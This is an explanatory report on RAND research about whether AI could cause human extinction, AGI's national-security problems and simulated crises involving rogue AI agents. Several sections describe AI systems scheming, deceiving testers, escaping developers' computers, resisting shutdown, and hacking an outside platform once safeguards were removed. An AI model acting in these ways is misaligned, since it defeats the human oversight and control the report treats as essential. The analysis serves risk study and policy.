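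RAND's researchers' conclusion about extinction doesn't depend on which of these happens, because they also considered the worst case, in which an AI fires every nuclear warhead. Nine countries together have more than 12,000. To kill all of the roughly 8.2 billion people alive, each warhead would have to kill about 680,000 on average. That might be possible in a large city, but not across the countryside, where much of humanity lives. There also aren't enough warheads to cover all the world's usable farmland with radiation.

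The remaining danger is nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and harvests fail. According to Vermeer, even an AI that aimed nuclear weapons at the places with the most to burn would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs. He and his colleagues judged a single nuclear winter unlikely to cause extinction.

The dinosaur comparison is weaker than the arithmetic about warheads because it puts an upper limit on the amount of ash but doesn't show how much people could survive. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review of the academic literature, notes that some past cataclysms might have wiped out humans if they had happened today. A nuclear winter could be milder than the one the dinosaurs faced and still be too severe for people to survive. It is more reassuring that people live in many different places and can store food, though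 this makes survival likely, not certain.

The nuclear finding also applies only to today's arsenals. As RAND's Edward Geist said in 2024, a country could build an arsenal that might kill everyone. But that would take many more warheads, and such a large increase would be hard to hide.

### Engineered pathogens

A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. To leave only 4,000 people alive, a disease would have to infect everyone and kill all but about one person in two million.

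These figures may be too reassuring, because the 800,000 survivors would be scattered. A city that once had a million people would have about 100 of them, probably without electricity or medical care. Some would die of other causes before finding one another, and there would be later generations only if enough of the others formed groups.

Vermeer and colleagues judged that an attacker could probably come close to 100 per cent lethality by combining pathogens, and that AI could help spread them quickly around the world. The main obstacle to extinction would then be people who avoided infection. Some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood what was happening, and an AI would have to reach and kill them too.

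The pandemic would also kill the people who run power stations and repair data centers, so the AI might stop working before it could kill the survivors. The researchers, quoted in The Sociable, say the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down". To keep going, an AI would need either surviving human helpers or robots that could do a wide range of physical work. Vermeer and colleagues could neither determine whether this scenario was a likely extinction risk nor rule it out.

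None of RAND's experiments on AI and biology tests this whole scenario, because extinction would also require large-scale production, worldwide delivery and a campaign against the survivors. If a future model helped a novice make one dangerous pathogen, that would be alarming evidence of the risk of terrorism but only modest evidence of the risk of extinction.

### Heating the planet

Ordinary climate change did not meet the researchers' standard. Even if carbon dioxide made much of the Earth too hot to live in, people could move to cooler places, including the poles.

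Some gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years, and industry can already make them in large quantities. Vermeer writes that a few hundred megatons of them would make all of Earth uninhabitable for people. The world makes more plastic than that each year, and 400 megatons is about 1 per cent of the roughly 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide that people emit annually.

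Plastic production shows that industry can handle such quantities, but plastics companies have no reason to hide their factories. An AI would have to organise chemical production on a similar scale while concealing its purpose, its actions and their effects from international monitors. Vermeer and colleagues concluded that nobody could do this by accident.

This scenario challenged their hypothesis the most. They called it a "true extinction threat" and a "potential falsification", but said it was unclear how AI would help bring it about. A government or another large organisation could attempt the same thing without AI.

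That reservation supports the hypothesis less than it might seem to. The researchers asked whether AI could be an extinction threat, not whether it would be better at causing extinction than people. If a large human organisation could carry out the plan, so could an AI able to do everything that organisation does. Nobody has shown that such an AI will exist, but it isn't hard to describe one.

### Four capabilities to watch for

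From the three cases, Vermeer and colleagues drew up a list of what an AI would need to cause extinction:

- the objective of killing everyone
- control over key physical systems, such as chemical plants or the means to launch nuclear weapons
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and don't discover its plan
- the ability to keep working without people to maintain it

Vermeer writes in his article that an AI that lacked even one of these would fail. The list can therefore serve as warning signs. Developers can test for some of these abilities, and governments can restrict access to the physical systems.

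Some of the signs are partly visible. Vermeer noted that developers were trying to make AI more autonomous and had observed that it could scheme and deceive. The L.A. Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) describes how OpenAI's systems broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, after OpenAI had turned off safeguards for a test. Breaking into a database is very different from controlling a physical system such as a chemical plant. Sella Nevo's report that models can now direct work in remotely operated laboratories is closer to the physical control on RAND's list. The ability to survive without people looks much further off, because AI depends on human workers for its electricity, chips and repairs.

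An AI's ability to deceive makes the list less useful as a warning, because an AI that could hide a plan from the whole world could probably also hide its objective from the people testing it. Control of physical systems is easier to check, because a government can find out what software runs a factory without knowing the software's objective.

A list of four requirements can also make extinction seem less likely than it is, because the requirements probably aren't independent. An AI clever enough to deceive governments might also be good at taking over industrial systems. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI had a 10 per cent chance of meeting each requirement. Its chance of meeting all four would be one in 10,000 if the requirements were independent, but 10 per cent if an AI that met one always met the others.

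The last requirement, surviving without people, may not apply to the greenhouse-gas scenario. Vermeer says an AI would have to survive the collapse of society because it would need to take further steps to kill the remaining people. That is true of a pandemic, but long-lived gases would keep heating the planet after the AI had stopped working, so an AI that did not care about its own survival might not need to outlast its victims. In The Sociable's account, the minimum requirements for this scenario are only the objective of extinction and the ability to organise production and hide it.

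### The advice against halting development

Vermeer does not think governments should stop AI development as a precaution against extinction. He argues that a shutdown makes sense only if people don't care much about AI's benefits, and they do. He would not give up those benefits to avoid a catastrophe that is possible but highly uncertain.

This conclusion doesn't follow, because someone can value the benefits of AI highly and still favour a halt if they think the danger is large enough. A 1 per cent chance of killing everyone alive amounts to an expected loss of about 80 million lives, even without future generations, whom Matheny counted in 2007. A temporary pause would also only delay the benefits, although people who needed them in the meantime would lose out. RAND's 2024 assessment had listed a pause among the possible precautions.

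Vermeer would have a stronger case if he argued that a halt has definite drawbacks and an unknown effect on the risk. The three scenarios don't show which models would be safe to build, so governments would not know when to end a halt. For the same reason, it is hard for them to know when continuing has become too dangerous. The four capabilities could help with both problems if governments agreed in advance what to do when a model showed signs of having them.

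Instead of a halt, Vermeer recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases and improving surveillance for pandemics. He also supports AI safety research, which would help prevent smaller harms that are more certain to occur. These measures would be useful even if no AI ever turned against people. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* argues that any harm a rogue AI might do is likely to come much sooner from a "rogue human" using AI. Limits on weapons and chemicals would hinder either one.

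### Would an AI have to kill everyone at once?

The Observatory argues that RAND chose the wrong test. An AI trying to take power would need to show enough strength, and weaken its opponents enough, to make people stop resisting. It would not need to kill everyone first, because conquerors rarely do. Once in control, it could cause extinction by any method and over any length of time.

The Observatory gives the example of the Netherlands, a country of nine million that surrendered in 1940 after German bombing killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam. That was about one death for every 8,000 Dutch inhabitants. An AI might need even less force if it could manipulate what people read and believe, or steal money and hire people to work for it.

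If this is right, RAND's figures for survivors matter much less, because isolated communities save humanity only if nobody can keep hunting them for decades. An AI in control could also more easily meet the requirement to survive without people, because it could make people maintain its power supply and build the machines that would replace them.

The Dutch case doesn't show that a takeover would need little force. When the Netherlands surrendered, it faced an army that had already invaded, as well as the deaths in Rotterdam. The occupation ended five years later because countries that Germany had not conquered kept fighting. An AI would have to gain control almost everywhere and keep it. The Observatory is right that conquest does not require extermination, but it doesn't explain how an AI would conquer humanity.

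A reader who commented on the Observatory's article defended RAND's narrower question, arguing that losing control to an AI would not make nuclear weapons any better at wiping out humanity, and that RAND had deliberately limited its study to methods that could kill everyone. This is a reasonable defence of the nuclear finding, which holds whoever has the weapons, but it does little to support any broader conclusion about the risk from AI. A method that fails as a single attack might work as part of a long campaign by an AI that nobody can stop.

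The claim that extinction could happen only on purpose is also weaker if an AI controls the world's industry. Such an AI could harm people while pursuing some other goal, much as people have driven many other species to extinction without meaning to, often by taking over the land they lived on. This is speculative, but RAND's three scenarios don't address it, because each involves an attacker trying to kill everyone.

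RAND also studied loss of control in *Infinite Potential*, a report on exercises about a robot insurgency. Vermeer worked on it with Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues.

### Could a superintelligence find another way?

The Observatory also objects that RAND gave no reason why a future AI would limit itself to nuclear weapons, pathogens and the climate. It says that choosing these three routes meant trying to predict the plans of something much more intelligent than the researchers.

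One commenter replied that even a superhuman AI would have a limited set of tools, and asked the critics to name a method that RAND had missed. The lack of an example is weak evidence that no other method exists, since a military planner in 1900 could not have listed nuclear weapons. Still, the request is reasonable, because a government can't prepare for a danger that nobody can describe. Vermeer's own article mentions people who expect a superintelligence to use nanotechnology, which was not one of the three cases.

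RAND's nuclear finding may hold even for a superintelligence, because greater intelligence would not add warheads to the existing arsenals. The obstacles in the other two scenarios are mostly problems of organisation, secrecy and physical work, which a more capable AI might solve, particularly if it had good robots or many human helpers.

Vermeer and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker could also combine the methods. They wrote that a pathogen might not have to kill more than 99 per cent of people if someone also fired nuclear weapons at the surviving population centers. If it killed exactly 99 per cent, about 82 million people would remain, or roughly 6,800 per warhead, compared with 680,000 without the pathogen. Many survivors would be too scattered to target, so the plan is far from proven. But the example does show that three methods that each fall short could be more dangerous together.

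The researchers also recognised that a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. Even if a first attack left enough people to rebuild, extinction could follow much later without further action by the AI. The few thousand people in Vermeer's article are therefore a doubtful safety threshold, since the survival of a group that size might depend on which disasters it faced while recovering.

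### How the finding changed in the telling

Vermeer's article is more casual than the report. Its subtitle says "a little math" shows that extinction "wouldn't be that easy", and he refers to a "superevil AI". The report's conclusions leave more questions open. The Observatory noticed the difference and thought the article played down many of the report's reasons for concern.

In places, though, the article is less reassuring than the report. It calls pandemics a plausible extinction threat, while the report says only that the researchers could not determine how likely the threat was or rule it out. Vermeer also says plainly that potent greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable. The article and the report differ mostly in emphasis. Calling extinction "very hard" to cause accurately describes the obstacles but doesn't indicate how long they will last as AI improves.

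Vermeer had become more dismissive of extinction forecasts by September 2026, when the subject was widely covered in the news. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, had estimated a more than 10 per cent chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade. The L.A. Times quotes Vermeer as saying that predictions of extinction are "better understood as prophecies" because they all depend on untestable assumptions about how events would unfold.

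That is a fair criticism of precise numbers, but it also applies to some of the reasons for optimism in his own study, such as the untestable assumption that isolated communities would survive.

The newspaper's columnist went further than Vermeer, writing that RAND's researchers thought extinction threats probably should be ruled out. That does not match their conclusion about pathogens or their description of the greenhouse-gas scenario. He also argued that the AI systems behind the recent hacking incidents were still under human control, because people had disabled safeguards or left the systems unattended. Carelessness may explain how the systems got the opportunity, but an unattended system that breaks into a company is not under anyone's control at that moment. RAND's study of whether an AI could kill everyone has no bearing on that question.

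### From extinction to coexistence

In October 2026, the political news site Talking Points Memo discussed a more recent RAND report on AI. The site did not name the report, but said it contained decision trees, definitions and assumptions about existential risk and living alongside AI. The writer found much of it hard to follow, but thought its recommendations were sensible. The report recommended that developers make sure new systems are safe before building them or releasing them widely, and that public institutions have a say in the decisions.

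The report may be *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026), which RAND published in March 2026. Its theme matches, but its summary doesn't mention decision trees or safety checks before release. The researchers included Edward Geist and Benjamin Boudreaux, who had disagreed in 2024 about whether AI was an existential risk.

Predd and colleagues argue that to benefit from AI, humanity needs a way to coexist with it that leaves people meaningful power over their own lives, and enough stability between competing countries to make such an arrangement possible. While the 2025 study examined whether an AI could kill everyone, Predd and colleagues consider what would have to be in place for things to go well. They therefore count the loss of human power as a failure even if everyone survives.

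Moon, who had worked on the extinction study, took up the same concern with Boudreaux in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026). They recommend that governments and organisations track how many humans belong to "decisive coalitions", groups with enough combined power to settle a decision. They also want organisations to check whether they could return decisions to people if AI began taking over too many of them, which would require keeping staff who still knew how to do the work. An organisation could make these checks every year, which might reveal a gradual loss of control long before anyone was in danger of being killed.

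## What national-security problems would AGI create?

AGI could badly damage a country's security without killing anyone. In February 2025, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND sorted the dangers into five problems: a weapon that suddenly gives one country a decisive advantage, a broader shift in the balance of power between countries, non-experts gaining the ability to make weapons of mass destruction, AI systems that act independently of people, and instability as countries race to build AGI. They argued that a policy aimed at one problem can make another worse, so a sensible strategy has to consider all five.

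According to Mitre and Predd's *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, RAND launched its AGI initiative in December 2023 to work out how the US government should respond if AGI emerges. Mitre's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025) summarised the paper of the same title for a Senate subcommittee in March 2025.

### The five problems

The first problem Mitre describes is that AGI might give one country a "wonder weapon" before any other has it, removing the fear of retaliation that normally discourages countries from attacking. His example is a system so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer networks that one cyberattack would leave the enemy unable to launch its own. He calls this a "splendid first cyber strike", adapting nuclear strategists' term for a first strike so successful that the victim can't retaliate. Mitre asked the senators what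 the government would do if a company announced that its next model could do, on demand, the work of a million programmers as capable as the best 1 per cent.

An enemy that lost its cyber forces to a cyberattack could still answer with missiles, including nuclear ones if it had them. The attacker also couldn't fully rehearse the strike, because it would have only partial knowledge of the enemy's networks. A cyber weapon like this would be more likely to decide a regional conflict than to disarm a nuclear power.

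AGI could also change which countries are powerful without producing any single decisive weapon. In Mitre's second problem, many armed forces get access to AGI, and those that adapt to it best gain influence, even if others developed it first. Mitre cites political scientist Michael Horowitz's view that, in military history, adopting a new technology has mattered more than inventing it. For example, Britain sent the first tanks into battle in 1916, but Germany used them far more effectively in 1940.

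According to Mitre, AGI could shift the balance between hiding and finding, between precision and mass, and between centralised and decentralised command. If AI makes it easier to find submarines or mobile missile launchers, countries that rely on hiding them become less secure. If it makes large numbers of drones easy to coordinate, the drones might beat a few accurate and expensive weapons.

Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) at RAND have since studied a similar list of contests in more detail, adding cyber attack against cyber defence. They suggested that the US military might have to change important parts of how it traditionally operates. They advised looking for uses of AI that exploit mass, deception, cyber resilience and mission command, in which a commander sets the goal and leaves subordinates to decide how to reach it (quoted in MIT Security Studies Program, *How Artificial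 Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, 2026). The advice to use deception suggests that the researchers don't expect better sensors to make hiding hopeless. Their study is about AI in general, so some of these shifts could begin well before anyone builds AGI.

The third problem is that AGI could help individuals and small groups make dangerous weapons. Mitre thinks it could become a "malicious mentor" that explains the specific steps to people without training. He accepts that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is different from building one, but he thinks other technologies, including AI agents that can do some of the work themselves, are lowering the practical barriers. His example is malicious software, which supports his argument better than a pathogen would, because an AI that writes the code has already made most of the weapon. The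 evidence on biology is weaker. In the laboratory trial with novices, the models of mid-2025 gave no clear advantage on the core tasks.

The fourth problem is that an AGI could itself become an actor in world affairs. Mitre imagines an AGI with advanced programming skills that escapes its developers' computers and begins to act across the internet. It might be misaligned, meaning it behaves in ways its designers or operators did not intend. In the extreme case, people could lose control of it, because a system has a reason to resist being turned off if that would stop it from achieving its objective. For instance, an AGI whose job was to keep a network running might treat a shutdown order as a fault to prevent.

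Nobody has seen an AGI do this, but OpenAI's systems broke into Hugging Face in 2026, which shows that AI can already attack outside organisations when its developers remove safeguards. An uncontrolled AGI would also be hard to deter. Deterrence works by threatening something an opponent values, and it isn't obvious what that would be for a program with copies on many computers.

The fifth problem, instability, could arise even if nobody builds AGI. Mitre argues that governments' beliefs about AGI may matter as much as the technology. A government that thinks a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage might build up its forces or attack first, and it could be wrong about the rival's abilities or intentions. Geist and Lohn made a similar point in 2018 about AI that tracks missile launchers.

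### How solving one problem can worsen another

In an interview RAND published in May 2025, Mitre said a sensible strategy should "not over-optimize for any one" of the five problems. His examples of strategies that over-optimize were a crash national programme to build AGI and a moratorium on developing it.

In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for AGI and acquire it, according to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025). Mitre said that this makes perfect sense if the only aim is to keep the United States in the lead, but that it might spur China to race too and so worsen instability. A moratorium until developers are certain they can control the technology would address the danger of a rogue AI, but China or another country might then race ahead and perhaps turn the technology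 into a weapon.

Mitre discussed only these effects. The table extends his reasoning to all five problems, assuming that the United States adopts each policy alone. Most of its entries are inferences he did not make.

| Problem | Crash national programme | American moratorium |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden decisive weapon | Makes it likelier that the United States gets one first, but gives rivals something to steal | Gives other countries time to get one first |
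| Shift in power | Helps less than wide adoption would, and secrecy could slow adoption | Lets rivals adopt better AI first, though US forces could still learn to use existing models |
| Non-experts with weapons | Could keep the most capable models from the public, but a leak would do more harm | Stops American companies from releasing more dangerous models, but not foreign ones |
| Independent AI | Probably leaves less time for testing | Helps, provided nobody else builds the dangerous system |
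| Instability | Could push China to race or to consider an attack | Could calm the race, or tempt a rival to take the lead |

The crash programme would help most with the first problem, a decisive weapon, so the case for it depends on how likely such a weapon is. If AGI changes the balance of power gradually, building it a year early in a secret laboratory may help less than having armed forces that already know how to use AI. The programme would also be pointless if the United States couldn't control what it built.

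Government control could improve safety in some ways. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* argues that private companies may be unable to protect very powerful AI systems, and cites RAND's work on the theft of model weights. A single national project would also have no American competitors, so it would be freer to test its systems carefully. Whether it did so would depend on how far ahead of China its leaders thought they were.

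Mitre's objection to a moratorium applies to one that other countries don't join. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) instead proposes that countries first develop the ability to monitor and restrict dangerous AI work everywhere. They might then halt frontier development worldwide until there was justified confidence that it could resume without catastrophic risk. If the halt worked, it would help with all five problems, because no country would be getting ahead. But it would depend on detecting cheating. A government that suspected a rival of running a secret project would have more to fear than it does now, because it would have stopped its own work.

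The five problems do not always conflict. Mitre said only that progress on one risk could unintentionally make another worse, according to NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), a summary of a talk he gave that June. Some measures help with several problems. Testing models before release could reveal both whether they would help a terrorist and whether they resist instructions. Better protection for model weights would keep a rival from getting a model that provides a decisive weapon, and a criminal from getting one that teaches them to do harm. But it could also make a programme more secretive, leaving other governments guessing about how far it has got.

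### Would a race for AGI lead to war?

The case against a crash programme is stronger if a race is likely to end in war. Mitre and his RAND colleagues Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller and Lily Hoak considered the risk of war in *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* (2025), an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. They examined six ways AI might contribute to future wars, beginning with shifts in the balance of power, and thought it unlikely that AI would cause a major one.

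In a separate working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash consider whether a state might go to war to secure the advantages of AGI for itself or to deny them to a rival. Political scientists call a war with the second motive a preventive war, in which a country fights now because it expects to be weaker later.

Before starting a preventive war over AGI, a government would have to believe that a rival was close to building AGI, that this would greatly change the balance of power, that an attack could stop it, and that war would be less harmful than living with the result. Doubt about any of these weakens the case for attacking. For example, leaders might think a rival's AGI would cut their chance of winning a future war from 50 to 20 per cent, but see only a one in ten chance that the rival will build an AGI with that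 effect. Waiting would then lower their chance of winning by 3 percentage points on average, which is a poor reason to start a war today. If they were certain the rival would build it, waiting would lower their chance by the full 30 points.

An attack might also achieve little. Bombing a data center would destroy expensive chips, but the engineers would keep their knowledge, and copies of the model's weights might survive elsewhere. The victim would have good reason to rebuild somewhere safer.

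The history of nuclear weapons offers a rough comparison. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear program in the early 1960s but decided against it, whereas Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons to respond with. The United States and China both have them, which is probably the best reason to expect them not to fight a major war over data centers.

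These arguments depend on leaders remaining unsure about AGI. If leaders became convinced that a rival was months from a decisive advantage, they might take risks that seem reckless now. American officials could make this more likely by boasting that AGI will let the United States dominate everyone else, even if that is false.

Other RAND work describes how AI could lead to war without changing the balance of power. In the 2018 study, leaders trusted an AI adviser too much, and under Mitre's fourth problem, an AI outside human control might provoke a conflict. In most such cases, people would still have to decide to fight, and they would have the usual reasons not to. That protection weakens as governments give AI more control over their weapons or leave themselves less time to check its advice.

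Much of the fifth problem would also remain even if the risk of major war were low. A rival could steal weights, recruit an employee or sabotage a data center's power supply without expecting a war to follow. An arms race could make everyone less safe even without a war, because it would pressure developers to skip precautions. RAND has continued to study these dangers with outside scholars. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) wrote about them in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection that Mitre and Predd helped to edit.

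### Planning without a forecast

Mitre and Predd forecast only that AGI, if it comes, will have profound consequences. They do not predict whether or when it will arrive. They treat AI that can replace or outperform people as technically credible, and write that assuming otherwise would risk leaving the United States "intellectually bankrupt" when AGI arrived. They also think the threshold for AGI may be unknowable, in which case people might never agree on when it arrived.

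This is a good argument for cheap preparations, which are worth making even if AGI is decades away. Mitre mostly recommends such preparations. He wants the government to avoid technological surprise by knowing what current models can do, what they might do next and how that would affect national security. He also wants operators to have the models. For example, since frontier models are already good at programming, he thinks military cyber operators should experiment with the latest ones and learn their limits.

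Mitre also suggested using the five problems to evaluate how the Pentagon's next National Defense Strategy dealt with AGI. For example, a plan to give every military unit an AI assistant would help US forces adapt to a shift in power. Checking it against the other problems would also mean asking what the assistants could do if they stopped following orders, and how China would interpret the plan.

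The advice fits the first two problems better than the fourth. An officer who works with a model every day is less likely to be surprised by what an enemy does with a similar one, but that experience won't show anyone how to control a much more capable system.

The timing of AGI matters more for expensive decisions. A crash programme has to rely on existing companies and factories if AGI is three years away, but the money might do more good in universities if it is thirty years away. A moratorium that would be tolerable for three years might be impossible to maintain for thirty. A government faces these choices even if it declines to forecast when AGI will arrive.

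RAND's commentary *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) is slightly more specific about timing. It says events could force leaders to change their plans this decade, or even during the current presidential term. It advises "humility and caution" in debates between competing AI strategies, and recommends preparing now for trade-offs and identifying practical steps that would reduce risk. Despite its title, its argument works for both optimists and skeptics about AI's prospects.

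### What the list can and can't do

Each of the five problems begins with "if", so people who expect AGI soon can discuss them with people who think it may never come. People who disagree about which danger is greatest can also check one another's proposals. Predd was still seeking this kind of agreement in 2026, trying with colleagues to turn polarised debates about AGI into work on concrete strategies.

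The paper reached audiences outside the defence world. In May 2025 Mitre, Predd, Jeff Alstott and Casey Dugan presented it at an online event, which Harvard Law School advertised in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). Predd also gave an interview to The Trajectory, a podcast, for a series on how the United States and China might cooperate over AGI. The host praised his "sober frame", in which leaders treat AGI as credible but deeply uncertain, and recognise that AI is progressing faster than governments' ability to govern it.

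News coverage tended to focus on the dramatic parts of Mitre's testimony. The Washington Times (2025) quoted his descriptions of the wonder weapon and of an AGI that breaks out of the box. Mitre did not suggest in his testimony that any of the five problems matters more than the others.

The list's main weakness as a guide to policy is that it doesn't rank the problems. When reducing one problem would worsen another, officials need to know which they should accept more of. A president who fears a Chinese wonder weapon and one who fears a rogue AGI could both agree with the list and then choose opposite policies. Mitre and Predd could fairly reply that a ranking would need probabilities that nobody has and would drive away some of the people they hope to bring together. But a government that adopts the list would still have to set priorities among the problems.

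Listing loss of control as one of five problems also seems to understate its importance. People can still respond if a rival gains an advantage or a terrorist gets a weapon, but a lasting loss of control could leave them unable to correct later mistakes. Control also matters for the other problems, because the United States can benefit from winning the race or adopting AGI widely only if the systems do what it wants. This doesn't show that loss of control is likely, but it does mean that anyone proposing a strategy that relies on AGI should first explain how people would control it.

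AGI remains loosely defined. Mitre and Predd refer in one place to human-level or superhuman cognition across "a wide variety of tasks", and in another to systems that match or exceed people in nearly all economically and militarily significant domains, which is a much higher standard. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that companies such as OpenAI revived the term in the 2010s and made it central to their marketing. This criticism isn't directed at RAND, but it partly applies to Mitre's reasoning, since he relied partly on technologists who thought AGI might be close, some of whom work for companies that profit when people believe this. His case for planning still holds, because it requires only that AGI be plausible.

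The vagueness does more harm when officials want to know when to act. The five problems require different abilities, so they could arrive at different times. A system that excelled at hacking but was poor at everything else could carry out the "splendid" cyber strike Mitre describes without being AGI under either definition. A malicious mentor needs expertise in weapons but no independence, while a rogue AI needs a lot of independence. A shift in national power requires AI that is cheap and reliable enough for wide use. Governments would do better to watch for each of these abilities separately than to wait for someone to announce AGI.

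Other writers have criticised treating AGI as a security problem of this kind, though they disagree about what is wrong with it. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* attacks a book by Craig Mundie, formerly of Microsoft, and others, who assume that AGI will be decisive in politics because it can out-think and out-fight people. The reviewer calls their account "riddled with contradiction". RAND's list is consistent, even though AGI is an obedient weapon in the first problem and disobeys people in the fourth, because Mitre offers these as separate possibilities and says only that each might happen. But planners can't assume in the same plan that AGI will follow orders and that it won't.

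*Strong Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an article from Marine Corps University, takes nearly the opposite view. It predicts that AI will exceed human cognitive ability within about a decade and immediately disrupt all strategic thought, and that conventional military frameworks won't be able to contain or manage it. If that is right, a list for evaluating a defence strategy is far from enough. But the argument depends on the kind of confident forecast that Mitre and Predd declined to make. Until events support such a forecast, governments have better reason to adapt their existing methods than to discard them.

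A more recent RAND proposal, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), recommends that the United States give priority to avoiding strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course development takes, and keep as many long-term options open as possible. The United States would neither try to win the race nor restrict the pace of progress. This gives officials more direction than the five problems do, because it puts getting through the transition safely ahead of leading it, but they would still have to decide which disaster to guard against first.

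## What did players do in RAND's simulated AGI crises?

In one RAND game, players managed a crisis in which uncontrolled AI agents were spreading around the world. Every group wanted to shut down machines that might be infected, attack the agents, and cooperate with other countries, including China. Many players thought the United States lacked the tools and plans to do this.

### How a Day After game works

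Players in a Day After game respond to a crisis already under way, then consider what earlier preparation would have helped. RAND researchers used the method in the 1990s for *Strategic Information Warfare*, a study of attacks on computer networks.

The AGI games last two hours and need no preparation, so RAND can repeat them with many different groups. Each game has 10 to 16 players. They often play members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level officials who advise the president on security, while a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. An expert briefs them on the crisis, and they discuss what it means and what to do. A second briefing then updates the scenario, usually for the worse, and they decide again. At the end they review their first response. Some groups also discuss what might have prevented the crisis.

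RAND sets the games 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like today's. Notetakers record the discussion, and analysts then look for the questions that decisions depended on, the capabilities players wanted, and the "playbooks" (ready-made plans) they wished they had.

Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) explain why RAND chose this approach in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*. They think AGI's effects could be so large and hard to foresee that the government will probably react to one incident after another rather than rely mainly on policies made in advance, so it should prepare for incidents. This is plausible, but players in a game that begins after the disaster will naturally come up with more ideas about response than about prevention.

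RAND runs the games on a platform called Infinite Potential. Around the time of the first published report, in October 2025, Rich Girven of RAND wrote that his team had run 52 games in a year, using nine scenarios and totaling more than 1,400 player hours. That works out at about 13 players per game. RAND publishes the results as after-action reports, each combining notes from several games.

### An attack with no known attacker

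RAND ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. The four groups had 50 players in all: 17 current or former government officials and 33 analysts from RAND or elsewhere. One group consisted entirely of current and former officials, while another had one government staff member and 11 analysts, nine of them junior.

In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that control water and power. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country, and there are reports of similar attacks abroad. The players do not know who did it.

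All four groups discussed who was responsible, because the answer determined most of what they would do next. If China had launched the attack, players considered it an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would also stop China from acting elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, the United States might need a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, the two countries would have to cooperate quickly to lock down networks. Either kind of cooperation would be difficult if the government was also mobilising against China.

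Players also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They called these "no-regret" options, although isolating a data center could cut off hospitals or banks that depend on it. Players asked for better estimates of the economic and social damage that emergency measures would do, but uncertainty about further attacks made them more willing to accept disruption.

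The second turn takes place a week later. The players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack, and that these agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking control of factories. The agents don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

Every group now wanted to counterattack, but the players were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics over a wide area. They also wanted to understand the agents' motives, partly so that someone could try to communicate with the agents. Two groups discussed the public's role but could not agree on it. Some players thought civilians might have to help by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed to recover.

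The players found that they lacked much of what their plans required:

- a way to examine an AI model quickly and trace its owner, since most of the people with the right skills work for AI companies
- a list of the infrastructure most at risk, for which they fell back on the broad sectors defined by the Department of Homeland Security
- the ability to shut down particular machines, many of which come from foreign manufacturers
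- backups for essential services such as finance, food and health care
- a back channel to China, set up before any crisis, for discussing a rogue AI

One group pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the communication networks the government needed to organise its response. Some players suggested building physical shutdown switches into robots and other machines. Two groups raised concerns about security and civil rights, and a switch that works on millions of machines would be an attractive target for attackers.

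The finding that officials need to identify an attacker quickly is partly a result of the game's design, because RAND hid the attacker's identity from the players and then asked them how to respond to the uncertainty. The players' other finding, that the best response to one suspect would rule out the best response to another, is more informative because it would also be true in a real crisis with the same suspects. Smith and colleagues don't report what each group finally recommended to the president, so readers can't tell whether experienced officials chose differently from junior analysts.

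### Lost jobs and foreign propaganda

AI stays under human control in many of RAND's other scenarios. The largest published set is 26 games about economic disruption, which RAND ran between April 2025 and May 2026 using two scenarios, Economic Crisis and Business and Civil Society. The players came from the United States, Europe and Asia. Some had served in government or led businesses and civil society groups, while others specialised in AI policy or worked at think tanks. Most games had 10 to 16 players and lasted two hours.

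According to RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios*, players in nearly every game warned that AGI could replace whole categories of workers faster than retraining or unemployment programmes could respond. They also thought government revenue could fall just as demand for public spending rose, even if the economy was growing, because people who lose their jobs pay less income tax and may need public support.

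Players repeatedly worried that a few AI companies could become powerful enough to resist oversight and influence politics. They found no good answer to competition with China, since adopting AI quickly could cause more unrest at home and adopting it slowly could mean falling behind. RAND's recommendations include monitoring the labour market in real time and authorising emergency spending in advance, so that it starts automatically when job losses reach a set level. RAND also suggests piloting shorter working weeks and a universal basic income.

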